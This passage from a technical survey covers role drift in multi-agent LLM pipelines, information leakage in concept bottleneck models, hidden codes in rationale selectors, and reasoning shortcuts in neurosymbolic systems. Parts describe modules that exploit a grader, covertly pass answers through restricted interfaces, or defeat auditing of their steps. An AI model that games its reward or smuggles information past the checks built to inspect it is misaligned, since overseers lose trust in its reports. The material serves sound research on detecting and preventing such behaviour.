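Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by the number of turns and adds a reward for each turn's influence, averaged over turns with nearly the same meaning so that wording matters less. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it when this makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single trained model. On OlympiadBench, the score fell from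 52.3% to 47.9% when the researchers restored the division by turns, and to 45.3% when they left out the reward for influence. When they had a separate model grade every turn, training collapsed within about 30 steps, probably because the agents learned to exploit the grader.

Measuring influence on the next turn can detect an idle module but not one that is doing the wrong job. A reasoning agent that wrote the plan, or that confused the planner with bad arithmetic, would also have a large influence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists idleness, which it calls free-riding, among five recurring failures of language-model teams.

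### Role drift

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, studied modules that do the wrong job. They define role drift as a module departing from its assigned role while the system's final accuracy holds or rises. They looked for it in two systems built from small Qwen2.5 models.

The first system answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia. One model turns the question into a search query, a fixed keyword search retrieves a passage, and a second model, the Reader, is supposed to answer from that passage. The Reader can also answer from memory, using what its weights retain from earlier training. This is often safer, because the search sometimes returns the wrong passage.

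The second system answers multi-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset. A Decomposer with 7 billion parameters receives the question and some passages, and splits the question into simpler ones. A much weaker Solver, with half a billion parameters, answers those in order. The Decomposer should refer to earlier answers by number, as in "Which other county does #1 share a border with?". Cao and colleagues chose a weak Solver partly because developers often pair a capable planner with a cheap executor, and partly because it gives the Decomposer more incentive to do the Solver's work.

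The trainable modules have separate weights and exchange only text, so no gradient passes between them. Their shared reward, which depends on the final answer, was enough to change their roles.

To test whether the Reader used its passage, the researchers replaced the passage with one that implied the opposite answer. For example, if the new passage places Mount Diablo in Nevada, a Reader that uses it should answer no when asked whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Before reinforcement learning, the Reader followed the altered passage 86% of the time. During training this fell gradually to 54% according to the paper's text, or 59% according to its table of results. A Reader that ignored passages entirely would get about 51%.

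The Decomposer changed more suddenly. The share of its sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 14% to 60%, and it tripled in a single pass through the training data. In one example, the task was to name the county bordering the one that contains Imperial, Texas. The Decomposer found from the passages that Imperial is in Pecos County and wrote "Pecos County" into the later sub-questions. The Solver still had to name the neighbouring county, so the Decomposer had done only part of the Solver's work.

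### The Role Anchor penalty

Cao and colleagues try to prevent drift by measuring what a module's role prompt does and penalizing training that changes it. They run the same model under the role prompt and under a neutral prompt that leaves out the role. For each possible next token v, the role utility is

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

A positive value means the role prompt makes the token more likely. Adding the same amount to every token's utility would not change which tokens the prompt favours, so they subtract the average over the five most likely tokens to get a centred utility, ū(v). The penalty compares the current model with a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning:

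L_role = average over positions of (1/5) Σ [ū_now(v) − ū_before(v)]²

Training then maximizes the reward minus λ · L_role, summed over the modules with roles, where λ sets the strength of the anchor.

In a made-up example of how the penalty behaves, the Decomposer has only two candidates for its next token: "#1", which fits its role, and "Pecos", which reveals an answer.

| Stage | Neutral prompt: #1, Pecos | Role prompt: #1, Pecos | Centred utilities | Penalty |
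|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.1 | 1.04, −1.04 | 0 |
| After training, case A | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 0 | 1.08 |
| After training, case B | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3 | 1.04, −1.04 | 0 |

In case A, the role prompt no longer makes any difference, and the penalty is large. In case B, the rate at which the model gives the answer away under the role prompt rises from 0.1 to 0.3, yet the penalty is zero because both prompts now favour "Pecos" more and the difference between them is the same as at the start. Cao and colleagues allow this deliberately, so that a module can improve at its task. The penalty therefore preserves the effect of a prompt, but the module's behaviour can still move away from its role.

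The penalty also can't do more than preserve the prompt's original effect, which was fairly small. Before training, the Decomposer put answers into 13% of its sub-questions under the role prompt and 21% under the neutral one.

In the experiments it worked well. These are the averages of three training runs:

| System | Measure | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
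| Reader | Follows an altered passage | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader | Accuracy with an irrelevant passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| Decomposer | Accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer | Sub-questions containing an answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |

The Reader's accuracy is surprisingly low for yes-or-no questions, where guessing should get about half of them right. This is probably because its prompt lets it decline to answer when the passage doesn't help. That would also explain its 3.0% accuracy with irrelevant passages, which Cao and colleagues count as good behaviour.

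### What anchoring costs

The Decomposer's system started at about 24% accuracy. Training on the reward alone raised accuracy by 31 percentage points, while training with the anchor raised it by 5.7. Cao and colleagues report that the anchor removed 86% of the gain, give or take 19 points across the three runs, though the averages in the table give 82%. They conclude that most of the apparent learning was the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

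That is plausible, but 86% is better read as an upper estimate, because the penalty might also have blocked improvements unrelated to giving away answers. To investigate, Cao and colleagues compared the directions of successive weight updates. Without the anchor, the updates lined up with a common direction during the epochs when drift was fastest. With it, they had almost no component in that direction, but they also had almost no consistent direction of any kind. The researchers suggest that there was little else to learn with such a weak Solver, but the strong penalty might instead have made learning difficult in general.

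The anchor's effect on the Reader is less clear. In the main comparison, the anchor lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. In separate runs that varied λ, a weak anchor raised accuracy from 34% to 41% and the rate of following altered passages from 75% to 90%. The unanchored figures differ considerably between the two comparisons, so the experiments don't settle whether a weak anchor makes the Reader worse.

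Other work suggests that a model can be kept to its sources without losing accuracy. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model that searches medical literature, summarizes the evidence with citations and then answers. Reinforcement learning on the answer alone raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with missing or unsupportive citations rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. They then changed the training so that the model received the reward for a correct answer only if the cited passage supported every claim in the summary. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. Because a single model performs every step, no module can take over another's job, but the model has the same incentive as the Reader to answer from memory.

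Unlike in Role Anchor, Chen and colleagues check the work directly, using a model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Their method requires a definition of good work specific enough to check automatically, whereas Role Anchor requires only two prompts. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a third method, rewarding a model according to how much more likely the supporting evidence makes its response.

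### Is drift harmless if accuracy rises?

A user who wants correct answers may not care which module produced them. If the search engine often returns the wrong passage and the Reader has memorized the right answer, it makes sense for the Reader to answer from memory. Enforcing separate roles can also lower performance. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that a planner and an executor trained separately did 5.63% worse than one model that learned both jobs together.

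Cao and colleagues reply that whoever deploys the system should decide whether it relies on the documents or the model's memory. People add retrieval to a language model for cases where memory fails, such as a fact that has changed since training. A Reader that has drifted toward answering from memory can seem to work until one of those cases comes up. Cao and colleagues argue similarly that people divide a question so that cheaper models can work on the parts, perhaps in parallel, and so that an auditor can follow the steps. A Decomposer that has already answered the question defeats both purposes.

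The experiment with altered passages supports the first half of this reply. It simulates a world in which every relevant fact has changed, where the anchored Reader was right 87% of the time and the drifted one 59%. In a real update, only some facts change. If anchoring lowers accuracy by 6.7 points on unchanged questions and raises it by 28 points on changed ones, it improves overall accuracy once about 19% of the answers have changed. The real threshold is probably higher, because the experiment gave the Reader the relevant passage, which a working search engine would sometimes miss. The drifted Reader might be the better choice for years for a slowly changing encyclopedia, but it could be a bad choice within months for prices, laws or medical guidelines. A weak anchor might avoid the trade-off altogether.

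There is much less evidence about replacing a module. Cao and colleagues say that a shortcut "may not transfer to new downstream modules", but they didn't test this by swapping modules. Modules that never trained together can be fairly interchangeable. In *PRISM* (2026), a system for simulated household tasks succeeded 74% of the time when GPT-5.2 handled both memory and planning, 72% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced it as the planner, and 70% when Claude replaced it only for memory. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) found that web agents with different models as planner and executor generally did better than agents that used one model for both.

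Joint training makes those swaps harder. Researchers who study teams of reinforcement-learning agents call the problem zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as training agents independently and then testing them together with no further training. *CooT* (2025) describes staying effective with unfamiliar partners as a fundamental challenge for such agents.

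If the Decomposer has drifted, the effect of replacing a module should depend on which one is replaced. A new Solver would probably work fine, since copying an answer out of a sub-question takes little skill, and an even cheaper one might work as well. A much better Solver would add little, because the Decomposer would still determine the answers. Replacing the Decomposer with one that only decomposes questions would be riskier. The Solver would then have to answer the abstract sub-questions that were originally too hard for it, so accuracy could fall even though the new Decomposer was working as intended.

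## Concept layers and text selectors as interfaces between modules

A planner that writes free text can pass almost anything to an executor, including the answer. Some designers therefore restrict what one module can pass to another. One design allows only the values of named concepts, and another allows only words copied from the input.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe the first design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept module g reads an input x, such as a knee X-ray, and gives a value for each concept on a list, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. A label module f reads only those values and predicts the label y, the severity of arthritis, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can overwrite that value, which is called an intervention, and see how the predicted severity changes. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point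 out in *Measuring What Matters* that newer software follows the same plan when a language model answers fixed questions about an input and a rule turns the answers into an action.

The training data contain the correct concept values c as well as the labels. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to use them:

- In independent training, g learns to predict c from x, and f learns to predict y from the true c. The label module meets g's own outputs only when the system is in use.
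- In sequential training, g learns first, in the same way. Then f learns to predict y from g's outputs.
- In joint training, both modules learn at once by minimizing a combined loss:

L = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_concept(g(x), c)

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. When λ is near zero, the result is an ordinary network, and when λ is very large, the method approaches sequential training.

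The researchers tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error on a four-level scale.

| Training | X-ray grade error | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
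| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The restriction did not reduce accuracy on X-rays. It did on birds, where joint training recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The joint system also predicted attributes slightly more accurately, so these figures are no evidence that training changed what the concepts mean. But an attribute counts as correct whenever its value falls on the right side of a threshold, and the label module can use the exact value.

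### What an exact value can give away

Suppose a system has to tell eagles from bats, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "has wings". The true answer is always yes, so a label module that receives true answers can do no better than chance. Now suppose the concept module outputs 0.90 for every bat and 0.95 for every eagle. Both values round to yes, so the concept module is 100% accurate. A label module that uses a threshold of 0.925 is also 100% accurate.

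This is leakage, meaning that information crosses an interface that was not meant to carry it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage by the inequality

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the module's output, Y is the label, and I is mutual information. The inequality means that the output predicts the label better than the true concept does. With the eagles and bats, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is one bit, which is enough to distinguish two equally likely classes. Inter-concept leakage is defined the same way, but with another concept in place of the label, as when the exact value of "has wings" also reveals whether the animal has fur.

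Joint training strongly favors such a code. Guessing between two classes gives a label loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Using outputs of 0.90 and 0.95 to distinguish them gives an average concept loss of only 0.078, so the code lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 9. With outputs of 0.990 and 0.999, the concept loss is even smaller and the threshold rises to about 125. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the bird task. Their label module also read each concept's raw score, before the function that squeezes it between 0 and 1, and on that scale 0.990 and 0.999 are far apart (4.6 and 6.9).

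Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced this kind of leakage with three independent yes-or-no concepts. The label was yes if at least two of the three concepts were yes. They jointly trained a system with only two of the concepts. They scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The highest possible AUC from the true values of those two concepts is 0.875. The joint system reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values alone predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

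### Leakage without joint training

Joint training is not the only cause of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage also occurs in sequential training, where the concept module finishes training before the labels are used and so receives no gradient from them.

The researchers took images of handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so the true answer to both was always no. They trained the concept module on these concepts alone, froze it, and trained a second network to predict from its outputs whether each digit was odd or even. Using only the true concept values would give 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

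Training did not reward the concept module for encoding whether a digit was odd or even. But its output depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and a nine usually looks more like a four than a zero does, so the output preserves some of the layout of the data. The "is a four" value correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The label module learned to use these differences in its predictions. The researchers also defined meaningless concepts by random planes through the space of images. These leaked information too, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

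Newer systems can make even less use of what their concepts mean. Many of them use a pretrained vision model to turn an image into a vector v, a matrix A to turn v into concept values, and a matrix B to turn those values into scores for each class. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that B(Av) equals (BA)v, so the two steps amount to one linear classifier applied directly to the image vector. With enough concepts, the choice of concepts hardly affects accuracy. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, such systems exceeded 85% accuracy whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. One influential version trained the two matrices one after the other, so joint training didn't cause the problem there either.

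Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step inside the concept module, which stops the two matrices from merging. They write that this forces predictions to pass through the concepts, but that seems too strong, because the concept module in the digit experiment already had two non-linear layers and still leaked.

### Narrowing the channel

Independent training goes further than sequential training because the label module learns from true concept values, which contain no code. The concept module's outputs may still vary in revealing ways, but the label module can't learn what the variations mean. However, it also can't adapt to the concept module's ordinary mistakes, which may be why independent training did slightly worse on X-rays.

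Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 also removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.95. The rounded values can still carry a code, since 112 yes-or-no attributes can carry 112 bits and naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. But such a code has to get some concepts wrong, and a designer can see that in the concept accuracy. Irrelevant concepts can also stay informative after rounding. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random concepts with values of 0 or 1 captured a surprising amount about the digits. This isn't leakage by the definition above, because the true values are just as informative, but it still misleads anyone who takes good predictions as a sign that the concepts matter.

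Even when Mahinpei and colleagues gave the three-concept system labels for all three concepts, each concept's value still predicted the other two with an AUC above 0.6. Adding an unlabelled unit to absorb a missing concept didn't reliably work. They also tested concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between the concept representations, and could still predict every concept from every part of the layer. This is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as a number and its square can.

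Since none of these measures is complete, researchers also try to measure what gets through. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They train one simple classifier on the true values of the first concept, then of the first two, and so on, and a second classifier on the learned values. Wherever the learned values predict better, the gap counts as leakage:

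LEAK = Σ max(gap, 0) / Σ (1 − score from true values)

For example, suppose the true values of one, two, three and four concepts give scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the learned values give 0.8 every time. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.6. The largest possible gaps add up to 1.4, so LEAK is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. Debole and colleagues applied this and other tests to systems that get their concept labels from a vision-language model instead of from experts. They found that accurate concepts did not reliably score well on the other measures.

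The measure is reliable only if the annotations it treats as true values are accurate. If an annotator overlooks a wing that the module detects, the module's correct answer can look like leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 of them used the bird photographs, whose annotations are partly noisy and partly missing. They propose testing on artificial data instead, such as pictures of robots that a program builds from known parts and classifies by a known rule.

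### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. The strongest part of the argument is that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every useful concept. If a list omits "has scales", a system that relies only on the listed concepts can't recognise reptiles well, however good its training. Any system that does better than its list allows must get the missing information from somewhere else.

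On the bird photographs, with only 22 of the 112 attributes, an independently trained system identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid system, which adds 500 unlabelled units beside the concepts, identified 73.3%. The hybrid's concepts were almost exactly as accurate. It also responded well to corrections. To achieve this, Espinosa Zarlenga added an intervention loss, L_int, to the training. This term scores the label the system predicts when every concept value is replaced with the true one, so it rewards a system for predicting well once a user has corrected every concept.

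The hybrid also seemed to use the concepts much as the independent system did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the label module. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five with the independent system, about as many as two independent systems shared with each other (4.5). Without the intervention loss, the overlap was 2.0. On this argument, a system without leakage would explain its decisions no more fully, since it has the same incomplete list of concepts, and it would be wrong far more often. The top-five comparison leaves out the combined effect of the hybrid's many smaller weights, which could be large with 500 extra units.

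Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra units hold any information in the input about the label beyond what the concepts provide (sufficiency), and if the information about each concept is in the value that a user overwrites (localization).

The paper concedes that some leaky systems stop responding to corrections almost entirely when the list is incomplete. Even benign leakage doesn't guarantee a useful response, because the response also depends on how the label module uses what it receives. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a system exploit accidental patterns in its training data, and that corrections may fail when conditions change. The paper treats the first objection as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to rebut it.

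*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, proves one of these concessions. Even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, correcting a concept can make predictions worse by any amount. Suppose a concept module mistakes red wings for brown ones at dusk, and an extra unit records that the photograph is dark. The label module can learn that "brown" plus "dark" means a red-winged species. If a user then corrects "brown" to "red", the label module receives a combination it has rarely seen, and a correct prediction may become wrong.

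They tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the system did worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding a penalty that applies whenever one more correction raises the loss cut this to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The penalty uses a stop-gradient so that training can't reduce it by altering the concept values themselves. The average harm was small even without the penalty, but that average covers all images, and a single prediction could get much worse. Users rarely check 50 concepts, so the system's performance after only some corrections matters more than its performance after all 50.

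### Selectors that pass on the answer

In the second design, a selector reads a whole text and picks out a few words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The chosen words are supposed to explain the prediction. Training rewards the pair for correct labels and penalizes long or scattered selections, but usually nobody marks which words the selector should choose.

The predictor never sees the words the selector leaves out, but the selector can still make the decision itself and pass it on through the words it picks. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which the selector picks a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other. The predictor is then right whenever the selector is, and the selection is as short as possible, but it doesn't explain the decision.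 Rounding doesn't help because the interface already consists of discrete words, and a choice between two punctuation marks is enough to convey the answer. Written reasoning can carry far more information.

A code can also look like sensible evidence to a reader. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, imagine a selector that first uses a hidden classifier to label a review as positive or negative. It then picks words to fit that label, choosing the three most positive words if the label is positive and the three most negative if it isn't.

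Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, looked for codes in a system that judged from beer reviews whether the writer liked a beer's appearance. The selector tended to pick colour words. From a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it chose only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector and the classifier that read its selections could have used some colour words to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one. The system's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the whole review. This suggests a code, but colour may also be real evidence of the rating if drinkers prefer the look of dark beer.

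Their remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words left over. The selector's loss now includes

max(L_selected − L_leftover + h, 0)

The two losses belong to the predictor and the third network. The term is zero only when the leftover words are worse for prediction than the selected ones by at least the margin h. It therefore penalizes a selector that picks a comma and leaves "thick lacing" behind. In the colour-word experiment, the three-network system selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing", and its accuracy rose to 80.4%.

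A second experiment gives better evidence of a code. Here Yu and colleagues also built a selector that explicitly predicts the label before choosing words, which makes a code easy to learn. A classifier given the full text scored 87.1%.

| System | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Selector and predictor | 81.4% | 74.6% |
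| The same, with third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that predicts first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that predicts first left more useful words unselected than random selection did, yet its predictor was almost as accurate as a classifier with the full text. This is hard to explain unless the selector and predictor shared a code. The third network removed most of the effect but lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

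But it may not have removed the code. Zheng and colleagues object that a selector can pick all the informative words, which satisfies the constraint imposed by the third network, and still encode its prediction in some detail such as whether the first word is included. The extra words would also make the code harder to notice. The table doesn't show whether this happened, because it measures what the selector left out, not which of the selected words the predictor used.

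Chang and colleagues make codes useless in a different way. For each class, one selector works on texts in the class, and a rival selector works on texts outside it and is trained to make its selections indistinguishable from the first selector's. The rival can copy a punctuation code, because full stops occur in both kinds of text, but it can't so easily copy words that are much more common in one class. Their proof that this works assumes that words occur independently of each other, which isn't true of real sentences.

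### Correlations that selection creates

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace these codes to the act of selection. In the full data, a full stop may be equally common in positive and negative reviews. If an untrained selector happens to pick it slightly more often from positive ones, the predictor sees a correlation that isn't in the full data, so cleaning the data can't prevent it. The predictor learns this correlation and the selector is rewarded for strengthening it, so the two reinforce each other.

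One experiment tested how readily a predictor learns from meaningless selections. It used a selector trained only to pick about 10% of each review, regardless of the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they seem to contain little real sentiment. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorized the fragments. The experiment therefore shows that a predictor can learn from almost any pattern, but not that a selector has built a code that works on new reviews.

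In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues used an attacker network to pick words from a negative review that would make the predictor answer "positive", and words from a positive review that would make it answer "negative". The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary predictor, though some of those successes may have come from real praise in mixed reviews rather than meaningless patterns. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to give both answers equal probability on whatever the attacker picked, and the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%. When the selector picked about 10% of the text, its F1 score against the words people had marked as relevant to appearance rose from 48.8 to 57.8, and accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.8%.

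Training against an attacker takes less labeling work than supervision because nobody has to mark words, but it can only remove patterns that the attacker finds. Supervising the selector directly would probably work better than supervising concept values, because a concept value can move from 0.90 to 0.95 and still count as correct, whereas a selector that picks a full stop instead of "thick lacing" visibly fails to match the words a person marked.

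## Learned perception combined with fixed logical rules

In a concept bottleneck, the designer labels the concepts, and the model learns how they determine the answer. In a neurosymbolic predictor, the designer usually writes the rules that turn named symbols into an answer, and a network has to learn the symbols from examples labeled only with the answer. Labeling symbols takes a lot of work, while rules such as arithmetic or traffic law are already known.

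Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the design with a simplified driving task. A network receives a dashcam image and outputs a probability for symbols such as "red light" and "pedestrian". The rule is that the car must stop if either is present. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian". If the system treats the two as independent, the probability of stopping is

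1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.2) = 0.92

Training compares this result, 0.92, with the correct action and sends the gradient back through the rule to the network. The rule has no weights, so only the network can change. But if the network had given 0.2 to "red light" and 0.9 to "pedestrian", the result would also be 0.92, and the loss would be the same.

### What the rules guarantee

The rules guarantee that the answer follows from the symbols. If the network classifies a light as red with certainty, a system that applies the rule "stop at red" can't output "go", even on an image unlike any in its training data.

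DeepProbLog, which computes its answers in the way just shown, never gives an answer that contradicts its symbols. Some other systems that learn from rules give a weaker guarantee or none. Semantic Loss uses the rules only during training, to penalize outputs that break them. The trained network then predicts the answer directly, so it can break the rules on new inputs. Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth, use the rules to choose an answer but can still produce inconsistent ones.

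None of these systems guarantees that the symbol "red light" corresponds to an actual red light. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A network reads three images of digits, and its only training signal is the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0. Rules that block an agent's actions at run time have the same weakness if they rely on facts supplied by a network.

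### Counting the maps that fit

Correct answers in the training data rule out many wrong readings, and in a small case it is possible to count the ones that remain. Suppose each example shows two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. One network reads the digits separately, and a fixed rule combines its two reports. The rule is either XOR, which gives 1 when the digits differ, or AND, which gives 1 when both are 1. There are four ways the network could map what it sees to what it reports:

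| What the network reports | XOR answers for 00, 01, 10, 11 | AND answers for 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|
| The true digit | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| The opposite digit | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Always 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The first row also lists the correct answers. A network that swaps 0 and 1 still gets every XOR answer right, whereas only the correct map fits all the AND data.

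*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a quick test for this kind of shared network, from work by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. The test puts the same value in every slot of the rule and checks whether two different values ever give the same answer. XOR fails because two zeros and two ones both give 0, while AND and the addition of two digits pass. When a rule passes, driving the error on answers to zero also drives the error on symbols to zero. With two symbols, the bound on symbol error shrinks only with the square root of the answer error, so cutting the answer error a hundredfold lowers that bound about tenfold. The argument also depends on having examples with the same value in every slot, because a systematic misreading shows up in those examples.

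The count changes if the network processes both digits together. It can then map each of the four possible pairs to any of the four, which allows 4⁴ = 256 maps. Under XOR, each answer comes from two pairs, so 2² · 2² = 16 maps fit. Under AND, three pairs give 0 and one gives 1, so 3³ · 1¹ = 27 fit. AND had no ambiguity when the network processed each digit separately, but now it has more than XOR. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives the general formula. If the training data include every combination of symbols, and n combinations lead to a given answer, that answer contributes a factor of nⁿ to the count.

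### Pedestrians and red lights

The driving rule has the same count as AND because three of the four combinations of red light and pedestrian mean "stop". A network that sees the whole image therefore has 27 maps that fit, and 26 of them are wrong.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a self-driving car's network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian. The car still makes the right decision every time. The network is then reused in an autonomous ambulance, whose rules allow it to cross red lights in an emergency. When a person is in the road, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the rules, applied correctly, allow the ambulance to drive towards that person.

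Even in the original car, the system would explain that it stopped for a red light when there was none. A proof that the car always stops for whatever the network calls a pedestrian would show little about whether it stops for actual pedestrians. But the confusion doesn't harm the car's decisions if nobody reuses or inspects the symbols.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut and define it by two conditions. Let p_θ(C | X) be the probabilities that a network with weights θ gives to the symbols C for an input X, and let p*(G | X) be the probabilities of the true symbols G. Let 𝓛 be the average log-probability that the system gives to the correct answers in the training data D under the rules K. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if

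𝓛(p_θ, D, K) = max over θ′ of 𝓛(p_θ′, D, K), and p_θ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

In a shortcut, the symbols are wrong, but no other weights would give better answers on the training data, so a network that is merely undertrained doesn't count. Unlike leakage, a shortcut needn't pass any extra information to the rules.

### Why more data may not help

To see when shortcuts arise, let α be a map from true symbols to reported ones, and let β be the rules. The map fits if

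β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

How many maps fit depends on four things. The rules determine how many combinations share an answer, and the data determine how many combinations the map has to get right. The training objective can add requirements, such as making the symbols match their labels. The network's architecture limits which maps it can represent.

Collecting more examples of the same combinations changes none of these. Suppose the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, with many different images of each digit. A network that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 gets both sums right, and would still do so after a million more images of the same sums. Adding two new sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would leave only the correct reading. The first is right only if the network reads 5 as 5, and the other sums then determine the remaining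 digits.

New combinations can run out, however. The XOR table already contains all four, and the swap still fits.

The loss can't be used to choose between maps that fit. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two digits that add up to 10, which could be any of nine pairs from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The loss depends only on the total probability the network gives to those nine pairs, so moving probability from one pair to another doesn't change the loss.

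### Right answers from wrong symbols

Marconato and colleagues tested whether systems learn the available shortcuts in practice. They trained three kinds of system on data that covered every combination, until they had 30 nearly optimal runs of each. One task was to tell whether the number of ones among three bits is odd, and another was to add two handwritten digits. When the network received the whole input at once, the systems learned a shortcut in every run on the three-bit task and in between 83% and 100% of the runs on addition.

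When the network processed each bit or digit separately, no run did. Swapping 0 and 1 works for two-bit XOR but not here, because flipping all three bits changes whether the number of ones is odd.

Separate processing was not enough when the data covered fewer combinations. In a second addition task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, with both digits even or both odd. The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with 21 symbols and four possible actions. These are F1 scores out of 100:

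| Task | System | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-parity sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Same-parity sums | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Same-parity sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with labelled symbols | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The systems usually got the sums right while misreading almost every digit. The driving result is harder to interpret because the answers were far from perfect, so some of the wrong symbols may be ordinary recognition errors instead of shortcuts. But the network recognised the symbols much better when it was trained with labels for them, which means that training on actions alone had left much of its ability unused. The labels also made its actions slightly worse.

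### Testing a rule set before training

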